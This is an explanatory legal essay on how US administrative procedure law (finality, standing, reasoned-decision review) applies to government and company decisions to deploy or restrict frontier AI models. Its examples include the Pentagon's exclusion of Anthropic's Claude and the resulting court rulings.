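# Whether procedural administrative law could discipline frontier AI deployment decisions

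## What administrative procedure is and who decides to deploy a frontier model

Administrative law governs what government agencies may do, how they must do it and how courts check them. The main US statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which sets the procedures federal agencies follow when they make rules or decide individual cases, and the terms on which people can challenge the results in court. The Act covers most fields of federal regulation, from air pollution to nuclear power. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. In 2026 federal officials also began deciding which of these models the military may use, who may have access to them, and when.

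A deployment decision is a decision to release, adopt, restrict, delay or withdraw a frontier model. Governments sometimes make these decisions, but more often the company that built the model does. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) treats government and company decisions very differently.

### Why Congress passed the Act

The APA defines an agency as any "authority of the Government of the United States" other than Congress, the courts, and the governments of the territories and the District of Columbia. The statutory text, in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, adds a few narrower exceptions, such as military authority in the field in wartime. The Commerce Department and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, are agencies, but a private company of any size is not.

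Congress creates agencies to handle matters it has neither the time nor the knowledge to handle itself. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) begins its account with the railroads. In 1887 Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first modern federal regulatory agency, because judges and legislators could not work out a "just and reasonable" freight rate for a particular line. The commission's specialists were more likely to succeed, but a shipper harmed by their mistakes had little recourse, since judges could not follow the economics and voters could not dismiss a commissioner.

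The New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme against the Great Depression, repeated the problem on a far larger scale. Congress created more than 20 agencies in 1933 and 1934. One of them set crop quotas for millions of farmers using statistical models that no single farmer could easily examine. Critics began to call the agencies a "fourth branch" of government, which the Constitution does not provide for.

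In 1939 President Roosevelt asked the attorney general to appoint a committee to study how agencies worked. Dean Acheson chaired the committee, which reported in 1941. President Truman signed the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) on 11 June 1946. This chronology comes from *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies agency procedure. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, describes the APA as the first government-wide attempt to "systematize" what agencies do.

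Under the Act, agencies kept their powers but in exchange had to work in a more open and regular way. A 1947 Justice Department manual listed four purposes: to keep the public informed of agencies' organisation, procedures and rules; to let the public take part in rulemaking; to set uniform standards for formal proceedings; and to restate the law of judicial review. The statute still broadly follows this list, with one part on agency procedure and another on the courts. A court reviewing an agency's action asks whether the agency stayed within the power Congress gave it, made a reasonable and adequately explained decision, and followed the applicable procedures.

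### Rules, individual decisions and guidance

How much procedure an agency must follow depends on the type of action it is taking. A rule is a statement with future effect that sets law or policy, usually for everyone in some class, such as a limit on what any factory of a certain type may emit. Making a rule resembles legislating.

An adjudication settles the position of particular parties and results in an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication* gives examples ranging from applications for public benefits to enforcement actions. Licensing is also adjudication, and Congress defined it broadly to include granting, refusing, suspending, revoking or attaching conditions to almost any form of official permission.

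Some adjudications include a trial-like hearing, but most do not. ACUS notes that the APA prescribes "virtually no procedures" for informal adjudication, which is by far the most common form of government action. The Act therefore requires much more process when an agency makes policy for a whole industry than when it makes a decision about one firm.

Guidance states how an agency reads the law or plans to use its discretion. The APA's terms for it are "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy", and an agency may issue either without first seeking public comment. Suppose the Commerce Department published a memo listing the safety tests it would like companies to run before releasing a model. A company that skipped the tests would not be breaking the law. If officials then punished the company for skipping them, they would be treating the memo as a binding rule that Commerce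 had made without notice and comment.

Congress also created exceptions that are relevant to frontier AI. The rulemaking requirements do not apply to military or foreign affairs functions, or to matters of public property, grants or contracts. An agency may also skip public comment for "good cause" if it finds that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. ACUS reports that courts read these exceptions narrowly. Even so, a government that deals with AI companies mostly as a military customer and a regulator of exports will often make decisions that one of them might cover.

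### The three duties

An agency must show that it weighed the relevant factors and give a rational explanation that fits the administrative record, meaning the material it had before it when it decided. A court that finds no such explanation can set the decision aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The explanation must also give the reasons on which the agency acted, so a plausible justification that its lawyers produce afterwards is not enough.

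Before it makes a binding rule, an agency ordinarily publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, accepts written comments from anyone, and responds to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. For that final rule, the Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of basis and purpose. As the Administrative Law Review's *The Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains, courts have read that text to require agencies to respond to significant comments.

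Agencies may not bind people through guidance. To compel anyone, an agency must make a rule or issue an order, and each is subject to its own procedure and court review. Without this limit, an agency could avoid its duty to take comments by calling its rules guidance.

In practice, the comment period is seldom the open-minded conversation that the statute seems to describe. *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, by Jones and Ünel, describes industry and interest groups that file comments mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit, and agencies that nearly finish a rule before inviting comment on it. This complaint is common among administrative lawyers. The procedural duties still have some effect, because an agency that writes its rule with a lawsuit in mind is writing for a sceptical reader.

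### Procedure as a stand-in for expertise

All three duties concern how an agency decides and leave the decision itself to the agency. If an agency studies the evidence, answers the objections and explains its reasoning, a court will probably uphold its restriction on a model, even one that many experts consider harmless. If it restricts a dangerous model without giving a reason, it may lose in court, though it can often make the same decision again with a proper explanation.

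These priorities make sense given what a judge can do. If Commerce restricts a model because officials believe it would help attackers break into power grids, a judge cannot rerun the tests and might not understand them. But the judge can find out whether Commerce had any test results, whether it considered the developer's reply, and whether its explanation matches the file.

Caputo calls the underlying problem the "capability-accountability trap". Government needs experts and complicated methods to deal with new technology, but the more it relies on them, the harder it is for courts, Congress and the public to tell whether it is acting lawfully and in their interest. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during the Supreme Court's deliberations in a 1984 air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Administrative law has responded by requiring records,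 reasons and disclosure, which generalists can check even though they cannot judge the science.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes two problems for the bodies that oversee agencies. Agencies know more than their overseers, and they may drift from the purpose Congress gave them, through internal pressures or because the industry they regulate has captured them. Procedural duties address both problems. A required explanation gives overseers information, and an agency that has to put its reasons in writing will find it harder to act on motives it would not want to admit. Public comment can also inform the agency itself, since the people a rule affects often know things the agency does not.

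Caputo acknowledges that the substitute has limits. Courts can make sure that agencies give reasons, but not that the reasons are good. The procedures also accumulate. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it published a 200-page preamble where Congress had asked for a concise statement.

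Caputo's history is a selective interpretation that, as Caputo acknowledges, puts technology in the foreground and leaves much of the politics in the footnotes. The trap is still a useful description of what judges face. Frontier models add a complication that is less pronounced in the railroad story. In the standard picture, the agency is the expert and the court is the layman. But the company that trained a frontier model holds most of the test results and employs many of the people who can interpret them, so the agency may depend on the company's account nearly as much as the judge depends on the agency's.

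### Who decides today

The head of a government agency or its procurement officials decide whether to buy an AI model and whether to drop it later. The best-known example is the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A California judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, but a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

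A government can also restrict what a company releases to everybody else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and lifted them on 30 June. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). An executive order from earlier that month had asked developers only for a voluntary 30-day review.

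Agencies also issue general rules, though they do not always write the rules they issue. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. The rule covers the hardware on which models run, not the release of models. According to BIS (2026), it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. The APA usually requires at least 30 days between a rule's publication and its effective date.

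Companies make the remaining decisions, which are the ordinary case. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes how Anthropic made Fable 5 its public-facing model and Mythos 5 the more capable one. Even the June suspension was partly Anthropic's decision. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

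Authority within the government has been moving towards the president. The president has long been able to dismiss the heads of Commerce and the Pentagon. Congress could once protect the heads of certain expert agencies from dismissal, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that allowed this, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. If Congress now created an expert regulator for AI, the president could probably dismiss its leaders too.

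These decisions fit awkwardly into the APA's categories. The Pentagon's exclusion and the Commerce order each singled out one company, and such decisions usually involve the least procedure. The chip rule counts as a rule under the Act, but it took effect immediately. The White House only made a request of OpenAI, which is not formally binding. The Act does not cover a company's own choices, because a company is not an agency.

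The remaining legal question is whether the duties to give reasons, answer comments and not use guidance to impose binding requirements apply to any of these decisions now. Where they do not, the practical question is whether applying them would improve decisions about frontier models or only slow them down.

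## Which deployment decisions a court can review

An agency that ignores its procedural duties usually faces consequences only if someone can take it to court. A federal judge will reject a challenge without examining the agency's reasoning unless the challenger shows that an agency made the decision, that the decision is final, that Congress did not leave the matter entirely to the agency, and that the decision has injured the challenger or is about to. Congress has also barred APA review of some decisions, including most export controls.

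### Agencies and the president

The APA's definition of an agency also covers a body inside a larger department, whether or not another agency can review its work, according to the U.S. Code's *Application; definitions* (2011). BIS is therefore an agency even though it is part of Commerce. PolicyRisk's *Title 5, §701* does not list the president among the exceptions, so on a literal reading the president would be an agency.

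The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives because the Commerce Department counted federal employees serving overseas, most of them military, in their home states. The Court held that Commerce's report was not final because the president, not Commerce, sent the figures to Congress. It also held that the president is not an agency. Out of respect for the separation of powers, it required an express statement from Congress before reviewing a president's use of statutory power for abuse of discretion.

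*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) applied the same reasoning to military bases. A commission had recommended closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard as part of a list that the president could only accept or reject as a whole. Senator Arlen Specter and others sued over flaws in the process behind the recommendation. They lost because the recommendation had no legal effect until the president accepted it.

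Under these cases, it matters who makes the final decision. Suppose Congress let Commerce recommend blocking a frontier model but gave the president the final say. The developer could not challenge either the recommendation or the president's decision under the APA. It could still argue that the president had violated the Constitution, or that the official carrying out the order had no legal power to do so. In 1952 steel companies challenged President Truman's seizure of their mills by suing the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, and won.

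Some offices around the president may not count as agencies. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 1996 that the National Security Council is not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI may have had no agency to sue when the White House asked it in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6.

### When a decision is final

The U.S. Supreme Court set the modern test for final agency action in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) and restated it in a 2016 case about wetlands. The agency must have finished deciding, so a tentative or intermediate step does not count. The action must also settle someone's rights or obligations, or be one "from which legal consequences will flow".

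The legal consequences can be indirect. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the Corps told a peat-mining company that its land contained federally protected waters. The finding did not order the company to do anything, but the opposite finding would have shielded it from a government lawsuit for five years. The Court held that losing this protection was a sufficient legal consequence.

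Practical harm alone may not make an agency action reviewable. According to the Congressional Research Service, earlier cases asked whether an action had a "direct and immediate" effect on the complaining party's daily business, and *Bennett* in effect replaced that test with a requirement of legal consequences. An AI developer that loses a month of sales because officials asked it to wait has plainly been harmed, but the request may have had no legal consequences. Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, argues that this requirement overlaps with the test for whether a rule binds anyone. If so, courts can hardly ever review guidance until an agency enforces it.

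Agencies can also avoid finality by leaving matters with their staff. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes a case in which an appeals court held that a letter from a division of the Federal Trade Commission was not final, because the commission's own rules let it disagree with the division later. The dissenting judge thought the court had looked at finality only from the commission's side and had ignored the position of the businesses that received the letter.

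The same structure would suit AI testing well. Government testers could tell a company that its model was not ready, and few companies would release it anyway, even if the head of the agency said nothing. Finality can also depend on unusual facts. In the dispute over Claude, a California court had to decide whether a social media post met the test for finality.

### Decisions not to act

The APA excludes from judicial review matters "committed to agency discretion by law", which usually means matters for which Congress has given courts no standard to apply. Courts read this exclusion narrowly when an agency has restricted someone and far more broadly when it has declined to act.

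The leading case on an agency's refusal to enforce the law is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners awaiting execution in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop the states from using certain drugs for lethal injections, because the agency had never approved the drugs for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend its limited resources, that it generally coerces nobody when it declines to enforce, and that its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

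A challenger can overcome the presumption if Congress has told the agency when it must enforce. The Court also left open whether courts can review a refusal to enforce when an agency wrongly believes that it has no power to act, or adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its statutory responsibilities.

The APA also lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, but *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) read this power narrowly. Environmental groups had sued to make the Bureau of Land Management protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. The Court held that a judge can order an agency to take only a discrete action that the law requires, and cannot dictate the content of that action if the law leaves it open. If a statute required Commerce to test every frontier model within 60 days, a court could enforce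 the deadline but could not decide whether a model passed. A court probably could not enforce a general duty to protect the public from dangerous AI.

No federal statute imposes even the first kind of duty. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, found no agency with specific authority over what AI models can do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards for AI but cannot enforce them. The executive order of June 2026 authorises no mandatory clearance or licensing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

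### Standing and the August 2026 ruling

The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and the courts enforce this limit through the doctrine of standing. A challenger must show that it has suffered or will imminently suffer a concrete injury, that the challenged conduct caused the injury, and that a court order would remedy it. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court observed that people can usually establish standing when the government regulates them, but that it is much harder when they object to how the government regulates, or fails to regulate, someone else.

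In August 2026 the Court took up standing to challenge presidential directives, in a case about elections. President Trump had signed an executive order on mail-in voting on 31 March. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security to compile lists of adult citizens for the states, the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting officials who give ballots to ineligible voters, and the Postal Service to propose a rule on ballot mail. Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued four days later. A federal judge in Massachusetts, Indira Talwani, barred the government from carrying out these parts of the order in those states before the November midterms.

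In *Trump v. California* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices put Talwani's injunction on hold while the government appealed. They reasoned that the executive order "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the Executive Branch". The states did not have to use the citizenship lists, and a president may choose which existing crimes to prosecute first. To review the postal rule, a court would have had to guess whether the Postal Service would propose one, how it would weigh the comments, whether it would issue a final rule, what that rule would say, and whether it would hurt the states. The majority refused to count the money the states had already spent preparing, because challengers cannot create standing by spending money against a speculative threat.

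The Court's reasoning is strongest on the postal rule, where it fits the finality test and resembles the Court's 2020 reasoning about a presidential memorandum on the census. It is weaker on prosecutions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, pointed out that the government had conceded in its brief that a state's refusal to consider a list might be evidence of intent to break the law. People who face a credible threat of enforcement can normally sue before it happens. The majority answered that nothing in the order's text tied the prosecutions to the lists, which is true but gives little weight to the government's concession.

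Sotomayor also objected that the government had taken inconsistent positions. It argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing because it might never carry out the order, but also that it needed a stay because being unable to carry out the order caused it irreparable harm. The majority replied that the injunction stopped officials from even trying to implement the order lawfully. That answer is coherent, since an injunction can disrupt an agency's planning before the plan affects any state, but it lets the government benefit from its own uncertainty about whether it will carry out the order.

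The majority also did not mention that the Postal Service had already issued the final rule. Talwani (2026), in *Order on Motion to Stay*, recorded its issue on 21 August, three days before the ruling. Judging standing as of the day the states sued is normal practice. But the majority also relied on ripeness, the doctrine that a dispute must have developed enough for a court to decide it, and courts usually judge ripeness on the facts at the time of decision.

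Waiting did the states little harm. They sued again over the final rule and won a temporary restraining order on 27 August, according to the U.S. Postal Service's *Application for a stay of the temporary restraining order* (2026). They won a preliminary injunction on 4 September. Ten days later the Supreme Court left that injunction in place, finding the government "unlikely to succeed on the merits", according to the docket of *United States Postal Service v. California* (2026).

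The ruling was provisional, but its reasoning also applies to AI. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes another part of the June 2026 order on AI, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement of existing law. This direction closely resembles the one in the voting order, and on the majority's reasoning nobody could challenge it on its own. If the president told Commerce to propose a licensing rule for frontier models, developers would have to wait for the final rule before suing, even if they had already spent money preparing for it. People who wanted stricter licensing would also have to wait, and if Commerce dropped the proposal they might never have anything to challenge.

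Directives lead to actions that people can contest. After an earlier order on national AI policy, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, according to Pillsbury (2026). Colorado can answer the department's arguments in that lawsuit, whether or not it could have challenged the order. A directive that named one company and told agencies to stop dealing with it would also differ from the voting order, because it would injure the company immediately.

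Timing is the larger worry. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a separate dissent, warned that the government controls when rules appear and "can easily game the system". A frontier model may lead the market for only a few months, so even a short delay can harm its developer before a judge rules. Commerce imposed and lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within June 2026. Courts can hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and too brief to litigate, but a later ruling cannot undo the delay to a launch.

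### Six decisions compared

The table applies these tests to six hypothetical decisions. It assumes that no statute bars review and that the challenger relies on the APA.

| Decision | Is the decision-maker an agency? | Is the action final? | Is it left to agency discretion? | Who has standing? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce bans a named model | Yes | Yes | No | The developer | The developer can get review |
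| Commerce makes a developer delay a release by 90 days | Yes | Yes if the delay is binding; doubtful if staff only ask for it | No | The developer | Reviewable if binding, but the delay may end first |
| Commerce clears a model for release | Yes | Yes if the law requires clearance; probably not under a voluntary scheme | No, if Congress sets a safety standard | Rarely, people who fear harm | Usually nobody can sue |
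| Commerce decides not to stop a release | Yes | Often there is no action to review | Presumed so | Rarely, people who fear harm | Almost never reviewable |
| The president orders agencies to restrict frontier models | No | Not reached | Not reached | Usually nobody until an agency acts | The developer must wait for the agency |
| A company releases its own model | No | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | No APA review; other lawsuits are possible |

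### Restricted companies and endangered people

A developer that the government restricts can usually sue, while people whom a release endangers rarely can. Drug regulation shows the same contrast. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decision to relax its limits on the abortion drug mifepristone. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they had no standing, because the FDA required nothing of them and their predicted injuries were too speculative. If the agency had withdrawn its approval, the manufacturer would easily have had standing.

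Someone who feared that a new model would help criminals attack a hospital would have to show that the release made an attack substantially more likely, that the attackers would use this model and not a rival's, and that blocking the release would make a difference while similar models stayed on sale.

Courts sometimes accept risk as an injury. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The group's expert estimated that the rule would give two to four of its nearly half a million members skin cancer. A year later, the same court required challengers to show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. Challengers to an AI release have no comparable way to estimate from a model's capabilities how many people it would harm,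 and the developer holds most of the test results that might help.

The developer's advantage is also limited because it depends on the government acting formally. OpenAI, for example, complied with an informal request that gave it little to challenge. A company that wants federal contracts, or early approval of its next model, has good reason not to sue even when it could. Anthropic did sue over the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, winning in one court and then losing in another.

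There is a reasonable case for treating the two groups differently. Courts exist partly to check the coercive power a government uses when it restricts someone, whereas voters and Congress can respond to a danger that everyone shares. But an agency that expects lawsuits only from the companies it restricts has a legal incentive to permit. Political incentives can favor restriction instead. Critics of the FDA have long argued that it is too cautious, because the public notices the victims of a bad drug and seldom notices the people who died waiting for a good one. AI officials do not seem to feel that pressure yet. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes the White House as saying in June that oversight of all new models would be "government overreach".

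States are the most promising plaintiffs. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars because the state was losing coastline to rising seas. But in 2023 the Court refused to let Texas and Louisiana sue for more immigration arrests, and the August 2026 ruling also went against states. To sue, a state would probably have to trace a loss of its own, such as damage from an attack on its computer systems, to a federal decision about a model.

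Congress can also give people a right to sue. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and go to court if an agency withholds them, without showing any other injury. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes such a suit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy for the framework the White House could use to review advanced models. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that the complaint alleges a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Winning would not change any decision about a model, but it would produce documents that might support a later challenge. Environmental statutes go further and let citizens sue an agency that misses a mandatory duty. Congress could do the same for AI, though the Constitution would still require each plaintiff to show a concrete injury.

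The APA lets any interested person petition an agency for a rule. The agency must answer and briefly explain any refusal, which a court can review, though very deferentially. The Massachusetts case began with such a petition in 1999, and the EPA did not formally find that greenhouse gases endanger the public until December 2009. An agency petitioned about frontier models could also truthfully answer that it has no power to act. Mark and Scher argue that a licensing scheme would need new legislation, because courts now expect clear authority from Congress on questions of major economic and political importance.

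Some challengers have bypassed the federal government and sued AI developers directly. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press, 2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices, and quote the executives' own warnings of catastrophe (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

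The federal rules of standing do not bind California's courts. In 2004 the state's voters limited private suits under this law to plaintiffs who have lost money or property, but the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending its own resources to respond to a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits may therefore be able to rely on the kind of spending that the US Supreme Court refused in August to count. They would still have to prove that building or releasing a frontier model is unlawful or unfair, and no court had ruled on that by mid-November. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

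## The duty to give reasons: the Pentagon's ban on Claude before a California court

A developer whose challenge is reviewable can ask a court to decide whether the agency's action was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The APA does not define these words, so their meaning comes mostly from Supreme Court decisions. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, applied several of those decisions to the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

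### How courts test an agency's explanation

In 1981 the federal road safety agency cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Most manufacturers planned to install automatic belts that drivers could detach, and the agency reasoned that the rule would therefore save few lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held the cancellation unlawful, largely because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. The Court listed four failings, any of which makes an action arbitrary:

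- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
- Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

The rule that an agency must defend a decision on the reasons it gave when it acted comes from *SEC v. Chenery*. The managers of a utility company had bought its shares during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them profit from those shares, citing court precedents on managers' duties. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that the precedents did not support the refusal and would not uphold it on grounds the commission had not used. The commission reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own regulatory experience, and won in 1947.

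For the same reason, a court normally reviews only the administrative record, which shows what the officials had in front of them, rather than hearing new witnesses. Judges look beyond the record when they need technical background or when the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith. An agency may later explain its original reasoning more fully, but it must make a new decision to rely on a new reason.

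In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court reviewed the Federal Communications Commission's decision to treat isolated swear words on television as indecent after years of letting them pass. The Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but does not have to prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency owes a more detailed explanation if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

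Pretext is harder to prove, because it concerns what officials really thought. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that Ross had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could have supported the question, but sent the decision back because the stated reason seemed contrived. Officials may start with a preference and have unstated motives, but the reason they give must be one they actually acted on.

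### The dispute over contract terms

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce them.

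In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

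Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". When the two met on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to the military or as essential to it. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

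### Two posts and a four-page memo

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". He told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" in a post on X and directed his department to designate it a supply chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic, and wrote that the decision was "final".

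Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation is dated Monday, one business day after 27 February. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party. He said the risk had grown because Anthropic had insisted on restrictive terms, asked for a role in approving operations, become "increasingly hostile" through the press, and questioned the use of its technology in a live operation.

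Hegseth signed the designation the next day, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had used section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress wrote to protect sensitive military computer systems from the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The section lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the procedures that normally protect government contractors, but it sets other conditions. The secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's regulations call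 for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against all three actions: the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the formal designation. The government then compiled its administrative record, and both sides asked Lin to decide the case without a trial.

### Which actions were final

The government's lawyers admitted that Hegseth had no legal power to order every military contractor to boycott Anthropic, and argued that Lin should therefore read his post as if he had not meant it. She refused because a cabinet secretary had announced a settled position with immediate effect, and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by declining to sign new contracts with companies that disobeyed. Several law firms had already warned contractors to reconsider dealing with Anthropic. Lin also pointed out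 that judicial review would lose its purpose if an agency could escape it by acting without authority. She held that the boycott was final agency action, and it could not stand because the government named no statute that supported it.

The post's other instruction, to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, was a closer question. Anthropic argued that only paperwork remained after Hegseth had spoken, and the government argued that nothing had legal effect until the formal designation. Lin did not decide the point because she found the designation unlawful either way.

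The president is not an agency, so Anthropic could not challenge his post under the APA. It could challenge the agencies that obeyed him, because the Act forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order without legal authority. The government's lawyers said these agencies were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected that argument for the Pentagon and eight other agencies: Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Lin found that their orders to drop Claude were final, and were unlawful because they carried out a directive that violated Anthropic's constitutional rights.

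Five more agencies (Commerce, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission) had begun to comply, but Lin could not tell from the record whether they had made final decisions. That is easy to accept for Veterans Affairs, which suspended access "until further guidance", but less so for Health and Human Services, which told its staff that it "will be disabling" Claude. An agency may therefore avoid an adverse judgment because its instructions were loosely worded.

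### Why the designation failed

Michael had written that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto" and so met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin read the definition as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, which differ from a supplier openly stating what it will not agree to. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of the July hearing, records that the company's lawyer, Michael Mongan, made the same point, arguing that a real saboteur would promise anything and then carry out the sabotage.

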